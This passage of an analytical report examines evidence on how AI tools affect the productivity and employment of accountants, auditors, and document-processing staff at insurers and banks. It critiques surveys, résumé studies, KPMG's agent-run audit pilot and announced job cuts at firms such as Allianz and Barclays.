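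The researchers also had records of hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized companies. Finally, in a pilot experiment, they randomly assigned accountants to categorise transactions with or without AI.

| Result for AI users | Source | Who is compared |
|---|---|---|
| 55% more clients supported per week | Survey | Accountants who use AI and accountants who don't |
| 21% more billable hours | Survey | The same |
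| 8.5 percentage points less of the week on data entry | Survey | Extensive users and non-users |
| Monthly close 7.5 days faster | Company records | Books kept with AI and without it |
| 12% more accounts in the ledger | Company records | The same |
| Faster and more accurate categorising | Pilot experiment | Randomly chosen groups |

The survey comparisons can't prove that AI caused the differences. An accountant with a lot of clients has more reason to try AI, so AI users may have been busier before they started using it.

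The company records are better evidence because the software reached different companies at different times, which allows a difference-in-differences comparison between companies that already have it and companies that don't yet. The comparison can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes that came with it, such as the arrival of a new finance manager who bought the software and also chased up late receipts.

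Choi and Xie (2024) first registered a stronger design, a randomised trial that would assign about 50 accountants to use AI and 50 to a control group. By April 2025 they had rewritten the plan around the partner company's data and added the separate experiment, for which they hoped to recruit about 300 accountants. They explained that the accounting firms in the field data choose for themselves whether to use AI. So only the pilot was randomised, and a test of categorising transactions doesn't show how a whole working week changes.

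### More clients a week, but not more clients

The 55 percent figure refers to clients supported per week. CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) reports that AI users and non-users did not differ significantly in their total number of unique clients. For example, suppose two accountants have ten clients each, and in a typical week one works on four of them and the other on six. The second supports 50 percent more clients a week but has no more clients overall.

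(With about 105 users, the survey could also have missed a moderate difference in unique clients.)

The time saved on data entry can't account for a gap of that size either. Cutting data entry by 8.5 percentage points of a 40-hour week frees 3.4 hours, enough for an accountant to do about 9 percent more work at the old pace. Some of the rest may come from working faster on other tasks. Users also logged 21 percent more billable hours but served 55 percent more clients each week, so they billed roughly a fifth less time per client (1.21 / 1.55 = 0.78). That would fit accountants dealing with each client more often and more briefly.

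Some reports say that AI users spent 8.5 percent less time on data entry, which is a much smaller saving than 8.5 percentage points of the whole week. For an accountant who spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week on data entry, the first is about one hour and the second is 3.4 hours.

Choi and Xie found that users spent more of their time on client communication and quality assurance. They describe this as a move to higher-value work, which is probably true for most accountants, though some of the extra quality assurance may just be checking the software.

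The AI cut the time accountants took to finish the books after the end of the month by roughly a third, from about 21.6 days to about 14. But these are calendar days, and accountants spend many of them waiting for a missing receipt or a client's reply. Closing the books 7.5 days faster could therefore save an accountant a few hours of work or almost none. The benefit to the client is clearer, since a lender or owner sees the figures a week earlier.

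Ledger detail is a weaker measure of quality. A company with 50 accounts would have 56 after a 12 percent increase, for example because the accountant splits payroll into salaries, bonuses and benefits. The added accounts make the books more informative if entries go in the right ones, but they also create more chances to misclassify an entry. Software that offers a long list of accounts might also raise the number whether or not anyone needs the detail.

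### Who overrides the software?

Experienced accountants used AI more for simple tasks and less for hard ones. According to the blog post, an accountant with one standard deviation more experience used it about 6 percent more for categorising transactions and 3 percent less for accruals. More recent tests suggest that this caution was sensible. In July 2026, Benchek and colleagues tested nine models, and all of them did worst on schedules and accruals, though one did equally badly on data entry. The best, Claude Fable 5, met 51.0 percent of the criteria for schedules and accruals, compared with 58.6 percent for data entry and 59.4 percent for reconciliation.

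Experienced accountants were also more likely to step in when the confidence score was low. According to the passages of the study that CFO Dive quotes, less experienced accountants may gain less, either because they rely on the software's proposals even when the score is low or because they make too little use of proposals that would help them.

A made-up month of 1,000 transactions shows why it matters which entries an accountant checks. Suppose the software assigns high confidence to 900 entries and gets 99 percent of them right, and assigns low confidence to the other 100 and gets 70 percent right. It makes 9 errors in the first group and 30 in the second. A senior accountant who checks only the 100 low-confidence entries and corrects every mistake among them leaves 9 errors in the books, about a quarter of the 39 left by a junior who accepts everything.

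However, experience doesn't seem to solve the problem completely. Accountants in general still tended to follow the software when it was uncertain and its suggestions diverged, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. The researchers worry that the software's errors then pass into the accounts.

Bookkeeping's usual checks are unlikely to catch a payment filed under the wrong category. If the software files an $86.40 restaurant payment under office supplies, the ledger still balances and still agrees with the bank statement, because the amount is right. The mistake can therefore reach the year-end accounts or the tax return, where meals and office supplies may be treated differently. A faster close and a more detailed ledger would not reveal it either. However, the software may well prevent more errors than it adds, because accountants with AI categorised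 more accurately in the pilot experiment, which is the best evidence on this point.

Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*, reports that more of the accountants surveyed were concerned about errors (62 percent) and data security (43 percent) than about job stability (37 percent). Nearly half said AI helped them meet deadlines more reliably and improve accuracy, and almost two-thirds named the automation of routine tasks as its biggest benefit. Most respondents were customers of an AI vendor, so accountants as a whole may well be more worried about their jobs.

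MIT Sloan also raises the problem of training people who have never done accounting without AI. In this study, the accountants who used AI best had learned before the software existed to recognise doubtful entries, presumably by making and correcting thousands of entries. A firm that gives all its entries to software will need another way to teach that skill.

### Why the study can't show effects on jobs

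Choi and Xie conclude that AI augments accountants and doesn't replace them. Their data support this for the accountants in the study, but all 277 people surveyed were working. If a firm had let a bookkeeper go or cancelled a trainee's job because of the software, the survey would have missed that person.

The two surveys were also only four months apart, and few people would have left in that time, so shrinking by attrition would be hard to detect. The researchers planned to measure retention, among other outcomes. But retention only measures whether accountants stay, and a firm can keep every accountant it has and still stop hiring.

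The productivity figures don't settle the matter either, because they imply very different changes in employment. Suppose labour is the whole cost of bookkeeping and the demand elasticity is 0.4. If AI cut the hours per client by 8.5 percent, employment would fall by about 5 percent. If each accountant could really take on 55 percent more clients, it would fall by about 23 percent. If accountants served the same clients in the same hours but gave them more attention, it wouldn't fall at all. The finding on unique clients fits the last case best.

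The accountants in the study used models from late 2024 and early 2025, which made more mistakes than current ones and so needed more checking. Murray reports that accountants used the tools mainly for bookkeeping and that audit, tax strategy and valuation were largely unaffected.

### What employers advertise for

The best evidence on accounting hiring outside audit comes from companies' own accounting departments. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the accounting profession* describes a study by De la Parra, Gallemore, Glaeser and Böke that tracked hiring at about 6,800 public companies over a decade.

  

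Companies posted about five fewer job adverts requiring accounting skills for each "AI specialist" they hired, meaning someone who combines AI skills with accounting work.

Suppose a company employs 100 accountants and 15 of them leave each year. It has to post about 15 job adverts a year to replace them. If it posts five fewer, its accounting staff shrinks by 5 percent that year without layoffs, and the accountants who still work there might not notice.

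The link may not be entirely causal. Companies that hire AI specialists may also be reorganising their finance departments in other ways, for example by moving bookkeeping to a cheaper country. Some adverts may have stopped listing accounting as a required skill even though the job survived. The AI also predates generative models, so the figure of five may be too high or too low for today's systems. Even so, the result helps balance Choi and Xie's because it covers jobs that companies never advertised.

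Vacancy figures seem to show the opposite. *Accounting talent shortage surges* (Cohn, 2026) reported in June 2026 that companies had an average of 17 open accounting and finance roles, up from five in 2025 and two in 2024. Such a steep rise may mean that different kinds of companies answered each year, and a few very large employers can raise an average.

More open roles also don't have to mean more hiring. A company that opens two roles a month and takes a month to fill each has two open at any time. If it takes eight months to fill each, it has 16 open, although it is still opening only two a month. If the shortage is real, though, a firm that can't find a bookkeeper may use AI for work that nobody was available to do, which displaces no one at first. A job is lost later if the firm finds that it can manage without a bookkeeper and withdraws the advert.

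Employers are also asking accountants for different skills. Mentions of AI skills in adverts for accountants rose by 67 percent, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Skills Mentions in Accountant Job Postings Rise 67%*, though that could be a rise from 3 percent of adverts to 5, for example. Mentions of financial modelling rose by 12.4 percent, while mentions of customer service skills fell by 9.2 percent.

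The fall in customer service in the adverts fits a little awkwardly with Choi and Xie's account, in which AI gives accountants more time for clients. The most likely explanation is that the two sources cover different jobs. The accountants in the survey serve outside clients, whereas many of the adverts are probably for in-house accountants, who have few clients. The jobs of a bookkeeper at a small firm and one in a corporate finance department could therefore change in different ways, even with much the same software.

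### Outsourced bookkeeping and shared finance centres

Some companies pay an outside firm to do some or all of their bookkeeping, and large groups often run a shared finance centre, a single office that processes invoices and ledger entries for all their businesses. Staff in these centres spend more of their time on processing than most accountants do, so they may have less other work to move to when software makes the entries.

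Evidence on jobs in outsourced bookkeeping is scarce. Choi and Xie's partner company sells to accounting firms that do other businesses' books, so their study covers a form of outsourced bookkeeping, but it measures clients and hours, not the firms' headcount. Job adverts can also mislead. A company that moves its bookkeeping to a contractor abroad posts fewer adverts at home even if no software is involved, and the contractor's new jobs appear in another country's figures.

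AI could also bring some outsourced bookkeeping back in-house. If software makes the entries, a finance manager may need only a few hours a week to check them, and may prefer doing that to explaining each odd payment to a contractor.

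## Has AI reduced the number of auditors?

Junior auditors spend much of their time on data extraction and clerical review. Audit firms have used AI for parts of this work since the 2010s, but the largest US firms employed far more audit and tax staff at the end of that decade than at the start. Researchers disagree about whether staff numbers would have grown faster without AI. Since then, the largest firms have begun using AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, for whole sections of audit testing. They have also reportedly recruited fewer juniors, but AI is only one of the likely reasons.

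### Which audit tasks are extraction and checking?

A typical test starts from one entry in the ledger, such as a $12,000 sale. A junior auditor finds the order, the delivery note, the invoice and the later bank receipt, and checks that the customer, amount and date agree. For a lease, the junior reads the contract, extracts the start date, the monthly payment and any right to renew, and recalculates the debt the company should report. In a warehouse, juniors count the stock and compare it with the company's records.

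Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 partners from the eight largest US accounting firms around the end of 2021 for *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* Their firms already used AI to match orders with invoices and customers' debts with cash receipts, and to look for unusual transactions that might point to fraud. They also used OCR to read contracts and leases. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (Law and Shen, 2024) cites a study in which auditors with drones and counting software cut the time for a stock count from 681 hours to 19.

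Other audit work depends on judgement. An auditor has to decide, for example, whether the company has set aside enough money to cover customers who won't pay, and whether it is likely to survive the next year.

### What changes when auditors test everything?

Document-matching software can check the whole ledger instead of a sample. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, the auditor would know the total error rather than projecting it from 50. Full testing also catches a single bad invoice, which a sample of 50 would miss 95 percent of the time.

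Testing every transaction can create more work for people, however. Suppose a retailer has 200,000 sales and the software can't match 1 percent of them with a payment. Reviewing those 2,000 exceptions at five minutes each would take 167 hours, while checking a sample of 50 sales at 20 minutes each would have taken 17. Full testing is worthwhile only if the auditor can explain many exceptions at once, for instance by showing that 1,800 of them are late-December sales that customers paid for in January. Reviewing the remaining 200 would take about as long as checking the old sample.

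Matching also shows only that records agree with each other. A fraudster who invents a customer can forge an order and an invoice that match. Testing the ledger's entries also misses any supplier's bill that the company never entered, so auditors look for missing bills separately, for example among payments made after the year end. An audit firm could use the hours it saves through automation to look for forged records and missing bills.

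### Two studies of the 2010s

Fedyk and colleagues and Law and Shen both used online résumés to study US audit firms before language models arrived, and they reached opposite conclusions about jobs:

| | Fedyk and colleagues | Law and Shen |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés | Over 310,000, from 36 firms | Over 407,000, from 648 offices of 163 firms |
| Measure of AI | Rise over three years in the share of a firm's staff with AI skills | Whether an office has hired anyone with AI skills |
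| Measure of jobs | Growth in audit and tax staff over the next one to four years | Logarithm of the number of auditors |
| Comparison | Different firms in the same year | The same office before and after, against offices without AI staff |
| Result for all staff | 3.6% fewer after three years and 7.1% fewer after four, for a one-standard-deviation rise in AI staff | 4.3% more auditors |
| Result for juniors | 11.8% fewer after four years | 4.7% more |

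Both teams counted someone as an AI employee if terms such as "machine learning" appeared in the person's job title or description. Such employees were rare, rising from 0.08 percent of staff in 2010 to 0.37 percent in 2019 in the data of Fedyk and colleagues. The measure is therefore a proxy for a firm's investment in AI, and neither team observed how much the auditors used AI.

Fedyk and colleagues found no effect on staff numbers in the first two years and no significant effect on the number of managers or partners at any point. This is what we would expect if firms shrank by hiring less. For example, a firm that hires 1,000 juniors a year, each of whom stays at junior level for four years, has 4,000 juniors. If it cuts hiring to 900 a year, it will have 2.5 percent fewer juniors after one year and 10 percent fewer after four, without dismissing anyone.

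### Why do the two studies disagree?

The 7.1 percent is a difference in growth. If a firm with little AI investment grew from 1,000 accounting staff to 1,300 in four years, the estimate implies that a similar firm with one standard deviation more AI investment would have grown to 1,229. Law and Shen object that slower growth isn't a fall in jobs and doesn't justify the claim by Fedyk and colleagues that AI "ultimately displaces human auditors." They are right that the number of auditors did not fall. But 71 fewer jobs than there would otherwise have been is still displacement, so most of the finding holds.

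The yearly figures that Fedyk and colleagues report work out to about 54,000 audit and tax staff in 2010 and 99,000 in 2019, though some of the increase may come from more people putting their résumés online. They treat a fall in these workers' share of all employees, from 35.5 to 32.0 percent, as early evidence of a shrinking accounting workforce. But the share fell because the number of other staff grew faster, with the number of consultants nearly tripling.

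Growth rates also give small firms a lot of influence. A firm that goes from 100 to 200 accountants has grown by 100 percent, and the four-year estimate uses only 117 observations, so a few such firms can change the estimate. Law and Shen chose a logarithm because it makes these jumps smaller.

The choice between comparing firms and comparing offices matters more. According to Fedyk and colleagues, audit firms develop AI in a few central hubs and distribute it across the firm as standard procedure. An office with no AI staff may then use the same tools as an office that has them, which would weaken Law and Shen's comparison of offices. The 11 partners Law and Shen interviewed agreed that firms develop the tools nationally, but said that local offices largely decide whether to use them. Law and Shen also report that their result holds when they date adoption from the firm's first AI hire instead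 of the office's.

Both results could be true at once. Suppose a firm has two offices with 100 auditors each, puts its AI staff in one and moves some work there. If that office grows to 104 auditors and the other shrinks to 90, the office with AI staff has gained auditors, but the firm as a whole has 3 percent fewer.

Law and Shen also include office fixed effects, which account for anything about an office that stays the same over time, such as its city or usual size. Fedyk and colleagues control only for the year, the firm's total fees and whether it is one of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). A firm that was already moving into consulting might have hired more AI staff and fewer auditors for that reason alone.

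Fixed effects don't solve the equivalent problem for offices, though. An office in a booming city may hire more auditors and its first AI specialist in the same year because business is good. Law and Shen acknowledge this and warn readers not to treat their result as causal.

They tried to get around the problem by using the share of each state's workforce that has an information technology degree. A higher share should make AI staff easier to hire without directly changing how many auditors an office needs. The resulting estimate is that hiring AI staff more than doubles the number of auditors in an office, which is hard to believe. States with many technology graduates probably also have more fast-growing companies that need audits.

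The result of Fedyk and colleagues also has a statistical weakness. Big Four firms are much bigger than the rest, so the controls for fees and Big Four status measure nearly the same thing. AI staff were also most common at those four firms. With so few observations, a regression cannot easily separate the effect of AI from the effects of size and Big Four status. Law and Shen repeated the analysis and found that the result was robust only with both controls. Including both is reasonable, so the result may still be right, but it is fragile. Fedyk and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

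The two studies support fairly modest conclusions. Firms that invested more in AI may have added juniors more slowly, and offices that hired AI specialists were not, on the whole, cutting auditors. A Big Four employee, quoted by Law and Shen from a 2019 survey, similarly expected that nobody would lose their job but that a growing firm would not hire as fast as before.

Both studies' data end in 2019, so neither says much about language models.

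### Agents that do the testing

In November 2026, KPMG (2026) announced a US system in which AI agents carry out audit workflows while auditors direct and review the work. Other large firms are moving the same way. Cohn (2026) reports in *EY leverages AI for audit* that EY is turning some of its auditors into AI developers. *AI*, an overview by two lawyers (Jones and Highley, 2026), says smaller firms lag well behind the six largest.

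KPMG has also tried using AI to do an entire audit, for an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized companies listed in London. A team ranging from partners to junior staff spent four months building more than 100 agents for it, according to Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*. KPMG ran the AI audit alongside a conventional one so it could compare the two, according to Umesh (2026) in *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company*.

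KPMG concluded that the AI agents asked better questions than its accountants about some of the client's finances and examined some issues more deeply. The agents still needed human intervention, according to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026). Ingham (2026) reports in *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans in FTSE 250* that KPMG's head of audit considers people essential to the process.

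This is impressive for a first attempt, but KPMG ran and judged the test and sells the service. A single audit also can't show whether agents catch the most serious errors, because most companies' accounts don't contain any. In Law and Shen's data, only about 3.4 percent of yearly accounts later needed a serious correction. If that rate still holds, 100 parallel audits would include about three or four such cases.

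The pilot saved no labour, since KPMG did the audit twice. It is relevant to jobs mainly because its costs favour the largest firms. Four months of work by a senior team is expensive for one client but cheap if the firm can reuse the agents on hundreds.

### Fewer graduates, but in which departments?

All of the Big Four had reduced their junior hiring over the previous two years, according to 2025 reports described in *Why we still need junior accountants in the age of AI* (2026) by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. ICAEW adds that each firm still planned to hire at least 1,000 juniors in 2026, with EY planning to hire 1,600. These intakes are large but could still be much smaller than before.

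These totals don't show how many of the recruits will be auditors, because the Big Four also hire juniors for consulting and tax advice. Demand for consulting weakened after the post-pandemic boom because clients can postpone those projects, but listed companies still have to be audited. If a firm that took 1,500 graduates (600 in audit, 600 in consulting and 300 in tax) halved its consulting intake, its graduate hiring would fall by 20 percent with no change in the number of audit recruits.

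The available evidence suggests that audit has held up better than consulting. In The Irish Times' *Big Four firms post more job ads for AI specialists than auditors*, the head of data analytics at ICAEW says that many audit departments are still growing, although most of the added roles are in technology and AI. A hiring manager at one of the four firms said that hiring in its assurance business, which includes audit, was growing by 6 percent a year. The same article describes consulting arms under pressure because AI threatens some junior roles there, so AI may be part of the reason for the fall in consulting recruitment.

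Both of these people work in or for the profession and have reason to sound optimistic. A growing department can also hire fewer graduates and more experienced technologists, which would hurt young applicants without reducing its headcount. Finding out whether young workers across the economy are losing out requires payroll data.

US accounting firms were cutting staff in 2025 while raising pay, according to *Higher Wages, Fewer Jobs* (2025), a study by the trade publisher CPA Trendlines. It attributes the fall in staff-level roles to both automation and the use of offices abroad, especially in India. The two causes are hard to separate, because standardising a task enough to send it abroad also makes it easier to automate.

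### More adverts for AI specialists than for auditors

The Financial Times classified more than 50,000 job adverts that the Big Four posted in six English-speaking countries since 2020. The Irish Times, which republished the analysis, reports that nearly 7 percent of the adverts in 2025 were for AI roles, up from under 2 percent in 2022. Just under 3 percent were for audit roles.

These figures are weak evidence of how many auditors the firms hired. The count leaves out graduate and intern posts, through which many auditors enter the profession. One advert can also cover several vacancies, as one of the firms pointed out. For example, if each advert for an AI engineer fills one post and each advert for audit seniors fills ten, a firm with seven AI adverts and three audit adverts hires seven engineers and 30 auditors.

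Many of the AI specialists will not work on audits, either. Some adverts were for people to advise clients on AI or help staff elsewhere in the firm use it. About four-fifths of the AI roles required coding, so few would suit an auditor whose work had been automated. The adverts are better evidence of where the firms are expanding than of what is happening to their auditors.

### Where do the savings go?

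If AI made audits much cheaper and firms competed on price, audit fees should fall. Fedyk and colleagues found that fees fell slightly after a one-standard-deviation rise in AI staff, by 0.9 percent after one year and 2.1 percent after three. Law and Shen found no change in fees. Partners in both sets of interviews mentioned the high cost of the technology, and those in the earlier set said clients expected to pay less.

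Audit fees may fall more when the client, rather than the auditor, uses AI. In the study of public companies described earlier, those that used more AI in their own accounting paid less for audits, by roughly $425,000 for a typical company, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler. For comparison, the 36 audit firms in Fedyk and colleagues' data earned about $4 million per audit client in 2019. A client's software can save its auditor time by producing clean records early. But companies that invest in AI may also be cutting costs in other ways, including by bargaining harder over audit fees.

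Lower fees would not protect many jobs, since demand for audits probably responds little to price.

### What the rules require people to do

Audit regulation also limits how far firms can automate audits. AS 1201, the PCAOB's standard on supervision, makes the partner in charge of an audit responsible for supervising the work and meeting the board's standards. In 2024 the PCAOB amended its rules on audit evidence to cover analysis done with technology. Auditors who use software to pick out items for investigation have to determine whether those items point to errors in the accounts or to weak controls. A firm therefore can't run matching software over 200,000 sales and ignore the 2,000 that don't match.

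A PCAOB board member warned in 2017 that data analytics was no substitute for an auditor's knowledge, judgement and scepticism (Law and Shen). The firms also advertise human review as a safeguard. PwC, for example, has emphasised human oversight while expanding its use of AI (Cohn, 2026, *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight*).

These rules protect the jobs of the people who supervise and sign, but they don't determine how many juniors an audit needs. Suppose juniors spend 700 hours on an audit. If agents take over 400 of those hours and juniors spend 100 hours reviewing the agents' work, the partner still supervises and signs as before, but junior hours fall by 43 percent, from 700 to 400.

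The result depends a lot on how thorough the review is. If juniors had to spend 300 hours reviewing, their total hours would fall by only 14 percent. A partner who is personally responsible for the audit has good reason to insist on careful checking, but a firm competing for clients has reason to keep the review short. Firms that hire fewer juniors now may also have too few experienced reviewers later.

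## What have insurers and banks done with staff who process documents?

Insurers and banks announced thousands of job cuts in 2026, and several named AI as a cause. The announcements rarely show how many of the lost jobs involved documents. More is known about how the remaining jobs are changing, mostly because a group at MIT spent about two years interviewing companies, including insurers and an investment firm, as they tried out language models.

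### Claims, submissions and medical records

Software for claims intake can do most of the clerk's paperwork on the burst-pipe claim, and similar software can read underwriting submissions, the bundles of papers that brokers send when a business wants cover. If a submission lists 60 warehouses and the insurer needs the address, value and construction of each, an underwriting assistant would have to type 180 entries. Extraction software can fill them in within minutes. But the cheaper systems that Zhang and colleagues tested often dropped rows from long tables, and a missing warehouse is hard to notice. If two warehouses worth $5 million each are left out, the insurer may cover $10 million of property that it never priced.

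Medical records are longer and less orderly. A claim for a back injury might come with 300 pages from four doctors, and the handler needs the date of the first treatment and any sign of earlier trouble. Finding those passages is data extraction. Deciding whether the accident caused the pain takes judgement, and the size of the payment depends on it. (Car repair estimates are easier, since they usually list parts, hours and prices in columns.)

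A firm can use a language model for only some of the steps. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) describes a technology company, code-named Zeta, that uses a model to summarise and sort customers' enquiries. A software robot then sends the same fixed answer to everyone who asked the same kind of question. Zeta didn't want the model to write the replies because nobody could predict exactly what it would write. A claims office could divide the work in the same way, using the model to identify that an email reports a leak and a script to open the file and ask for the missing invoice date.

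Near the end of the MIT study, companies had begun to discuss AI agents that would handle more of the steps themselves, such as quoting an insurance price straight from an application. Armstrong and Shah see these agents as an advance on software robots, not a new kind of technology. Firms adopted the robots slowly, partly because the routines the robots copied kept changing.

### What the MIT researchers saw in finance and insurance

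Between 2023 and 2025, the MIT team interviewed people at more than 20 companies in finance, insurance and real estate, health care, retail and manufacturing, and met with representatives of more than 50. Most were large, long-established firms. Google helped fund the work, and many of the people interviewed were managers, so the study is better evidence of what companies intended than of how clerks experienced automation.

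Lambda, the study's name for a Fortune 500 insurer, had used AI in claims processing for years when its executives ordered an internal chatbot in April 2023. They wanted it ready by 1 May, and thousands of employees were soon using it after a ten-minute tutorial. That year the company also collected more than 300 ideas for using generative AI and chose about 30 to turn into live applications.

Epsilon, another insurer, covers valuable assets. Its field agents inspect a property, compare it with long manuals and write up the risk. Epsilon wanted AI to find the relevant standards and help with the write-up, so that agents would spend less time searching and more time checking the AI's work. This was still a plan when Armstrong and Shah described it, and they give no figure for time saved.

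MFS, an investment firm, explored using AI to help answer requests for proposals, the long questionnaires that large clients send before they hire a manager. A team had to collect the answers from experts across the firm. MFS hoped that AI could use text the firm had already approved to write a first draft for the team to edit.

That kind of saving is unlikely to eliminate many jobs. If 40 experts each spent an hour a week on proposals and AI halved it, the firm would save 20 hours a week, but each expert would have only half an hour less work. By contrast, a claims office that saved 20 hours a week on typing would free up half of one clerk's job. Armstrong and Shah call the MFS case a "cafeteria problem" because staff used to solve it by finding the right expert at lunch. Most document processing is what they call a "bottleneck problem", in which near-routine tasks pile up and keep skilled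 people from harder work.

Where companies used AI on such bottlenecks, workers moved from doing the task to supervising it. Armstrong and Shah point out that supervisory jobs vary a lot in quality. Operators of complex systems in nuclear power and aerospace have interesting, well-paid work, while factory workers who mind automated machines often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those posts. Jobs handling exceptions could also be good or bad, and at Cabot Bank they were better on one floor than on the other. The work is tedious if a clerk only approves values one after another, but better than before if the clerk settles everything wrong with a claim.

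Some of the companies tried using AI to extract facts from messy internal records, but Armstrong and Shah found no evidence that this worked. One obstacle was the lack of structured data to check the answers against. Newer models read documents better, but an insurer with 30 years of scanned policies and no reliable index would still struggle to tell whether the model was right.

### Did anyone measure the time saved?

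At first, the companies in the MIT study counted how many employees used a tool rather than measuring its results. After about a year, finance departments wanted to see a return, and managers began reporting the hours or percentage of time that a tool saved on a task. The researchers found no company using a method to value tools that employees applied in their own way. Companies treated subscriptions to these tools as an ordinary cost, like computers.

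Armstrong and Shah note that the next question was often what employees did with the hours saved. To answer that, an insurer would have to track claims handlers or underwriters before and after they got the software, recording minutes per case, the straight-through rate, errors and staff numbers together. None of the insurers in the study supplied all of these figures. The experiment with court staff checking default judgments is closer to clerical review than anything in these company accounts.

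There is better field evidence for telephone work, which takes up much of a claims clerk's day. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR, describes a study of customer support agents in a large call centre. An AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent on average, and novices and less skilled agents resolved 30 percent more issues an hour. The most skilled agents didn't get faster, and the quality of their answers fell slightly.

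If call volume stays the same, a 15 percent rise in productivity means a call centre needs 13 percent fewer agent hours (1/1.15 = 0.87). The gains for novices could also make it cheaper to replace experienced staff with new ones, which would not show up in total headcount.

Armstrong and Shah saw no significant layoffs at the companies they studied. This is useful evidence about the first three years but weaker evidence about 2026, because their interviews ended before the largest announcements. Managers who agree to discuss their AI projects with a university may also be the ones with good news. The researchers expect a long-established firm to need more than three years to transform its workforce, and say the big change may come from new companies that organise the work differently from the start.

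### Allianz, ERGO and Acrisure

In July 2026 Tomas Kunzmann, the chief executive of Allianz Partners, confirmed that the company would cut 1,500 to 1,800 jobs in Europe and named AI as the reason. Allianz Partners is the travel insurance and assistance arm of Allianz, Europe's largest insurer. Sellers (2026), in *Allianz confirms hundreds of job cuts as AI reshapes insurance*, reports that Allianz Partners employs more than 22,000 people, about 14,000 of whom handle enquiries and claims by phone.

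The company is making the cuts through severance agreements, early retirement and voluntary leave, after six months of talks with works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in several European countries. The trade press had reported the same range of numbers the previous November, so staff had a long warning.

Allianz Partners' figures don't show how much of this is document work. An agent who takes a call about a cancelled flight also opens the claim, asks for the receipts and types in the details, so a phone job includes some data extraction. If all the cuts fell on the phone staff, the company would lose 11 to 13 percent of them, about what the call-centre study's results would imply with steady demand. This is only a rough check, because some of the cuts may fall elsewhere and current software can settle some cases without an agent, which the assistant in that study was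 not designed to do.

ERGO, Munich Re's main consumer insurance business, plans to cut about 1,000 jobs in Germany by 2030 as it automates traditional insurance tasks. That is about 250 jobs a year over four years, which a large insurer could probably cut by not replacing people who retire.

Acrisure, a US insurance broker, comes closest to giving a number for clerical staff. It cut 400 accounting and back-office jobs in October 2025, and in May 2026 it announced 2,250 more cuts, about 11 percent of its workforce, to run through 2027 (Snape, 2026, *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?*). The first round makes up about 15 percent of the 2,650 cuts. The second may include more back-office staff, so the back-office share of all the cuts is probably higher.

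Snape also quotes Peter McMurtrie, a consultant to insurers, who expects the most disruption in routine claims processing, customer service and underwriting support. He believes insurers will still need experienced people for complex decisions. This is a sensible view of the technology, although his consultancy helps insurers reorganise and so has an interest in them doing it.

### Barclays and other banks

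Banks have similar queues of documents besides loan files. Identity-check staff compare passports and proofs of address with what customers declared, and look into names that resemble one on a sanctions list. Payments staff repair transfers that stopped because a field was missing or a name didn't match the account. Operations analysts find out why two sets of records disagree. In all three jobs, older software already passed the items without problems, and people worked on the exceptions. Language models can take on some of those exceptions because they can read the letters or emails that explain them.

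Staff numbers in these offices may be falling without any announcement. Crosman reported in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (July 2026) that banks were freezing hiring in some areas as they deployed more AI.

Barclays announced the most detailed plan on 22 October 2026. It expects to cut about 5,000 jobs during the year, roughly 5 percent of its workforce, and had cut about 1,000 of them by the end of June. The plan should contribute to more than £1.1 billion of gross savings in 2027. Anna Cross, the finance director, told analysts that support functions account for about 60 percent of the bank's restructuring actions. Mawson (2026) reports in *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs* that the bank will need fewer developers, for example, because AI has raised their productivity.

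Several news outlets reported this as 60 percent of the jobs. EconoTimes' *Barclays Expects Workforce Reduction of About 5,000 in Cost Drive* (2026) points out that Cross gave a share of actions, not jobs. One action could close a team of five or a department of 500. Even if the share applied to jobs, it would mean about 3,000 posts in support functions, including developers, who don't process documents. Barclays gave no figure for people who process loans, payments or identity checks.

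Cross did give two other measures, though neither has much to do with reading documents. Calls to the bank fell by 10 percent over the year because customers could do more for themselves, and call centre staff became more productive. Employees per branch also fell by about 10 percent after changes to branch staffing.

The job cuts can't explain all of the £1.1 billion in savings. If each post cost the bank £100,000 a year, cutting 5,000 posts would save £500 million, less than half of that amount. The rest has to come from elsewhere, such as old computer systems, suppliers or earlier rounds of cuts. The bank forecasts that its total costs will barely fall, from about £18.5 billion in 2026 to £18.4 billion in 2027. If the savings are on top of those already made in 2026, other spending will rise by about £1 billion.

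Other banks give less detail. NatWest reduced its headcount by 1,400 in the first nine months of 2026, including 1,000 in the third quarter, according to *Barclays and Natwest signal start of banking’s AI job squeeze* (Norman, 2026). About a quarter of the reduction came from the sale of Mentor, a consultancy business. Many of those people presumably kept their jobs under the new owner, so the fall in headcount would overstate the number of jobs lost.

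Standard Chartered announced in May that it would cut more than 7,000 jobs in corporate functions by 2030 as it uses more AI and automation. Corporate functions are departments that serve the rest of a bank, such as finance, risk and human resources, and they include many people who check records. Goldman Sachs said in October 2025 that it would cut a limited number of roles and hire more slowly as part of its AI programme, but it did not say how many jobs it would cut.

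HSBC's planned job cuts extend beyond clerical work to staff who mostly give advice. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the bank will remove about half of the management and specialist posts in its UK wealth division and 70 percent of the financial advisers.

| Company | Cut | What the company's figures show about document work |
|---|---|---|
| Allianz Partners | 1,500–1,800 jobs (7–8%) | No split; most staff handle enquiries and claims by phone |
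| ERGO | About 1,000 jobs in Germany by 2030 | No split; the company is automating traditional insurance tasks |
| Acrisure | 400 jobs, then 2,250 (about 11%) | The first 400 were in accounting and the back office |
| Barclays | About 5,000 jobs in 2026 (5%) | No split; 60% of actions are in support functions, including developers |
| NatWest | 1,400 jobs by September 2026 | No split; about a quarter came from selling a business |
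| Standard Chartered | More than 7,000 jobs by 2030 | No split; all in corporate functions |
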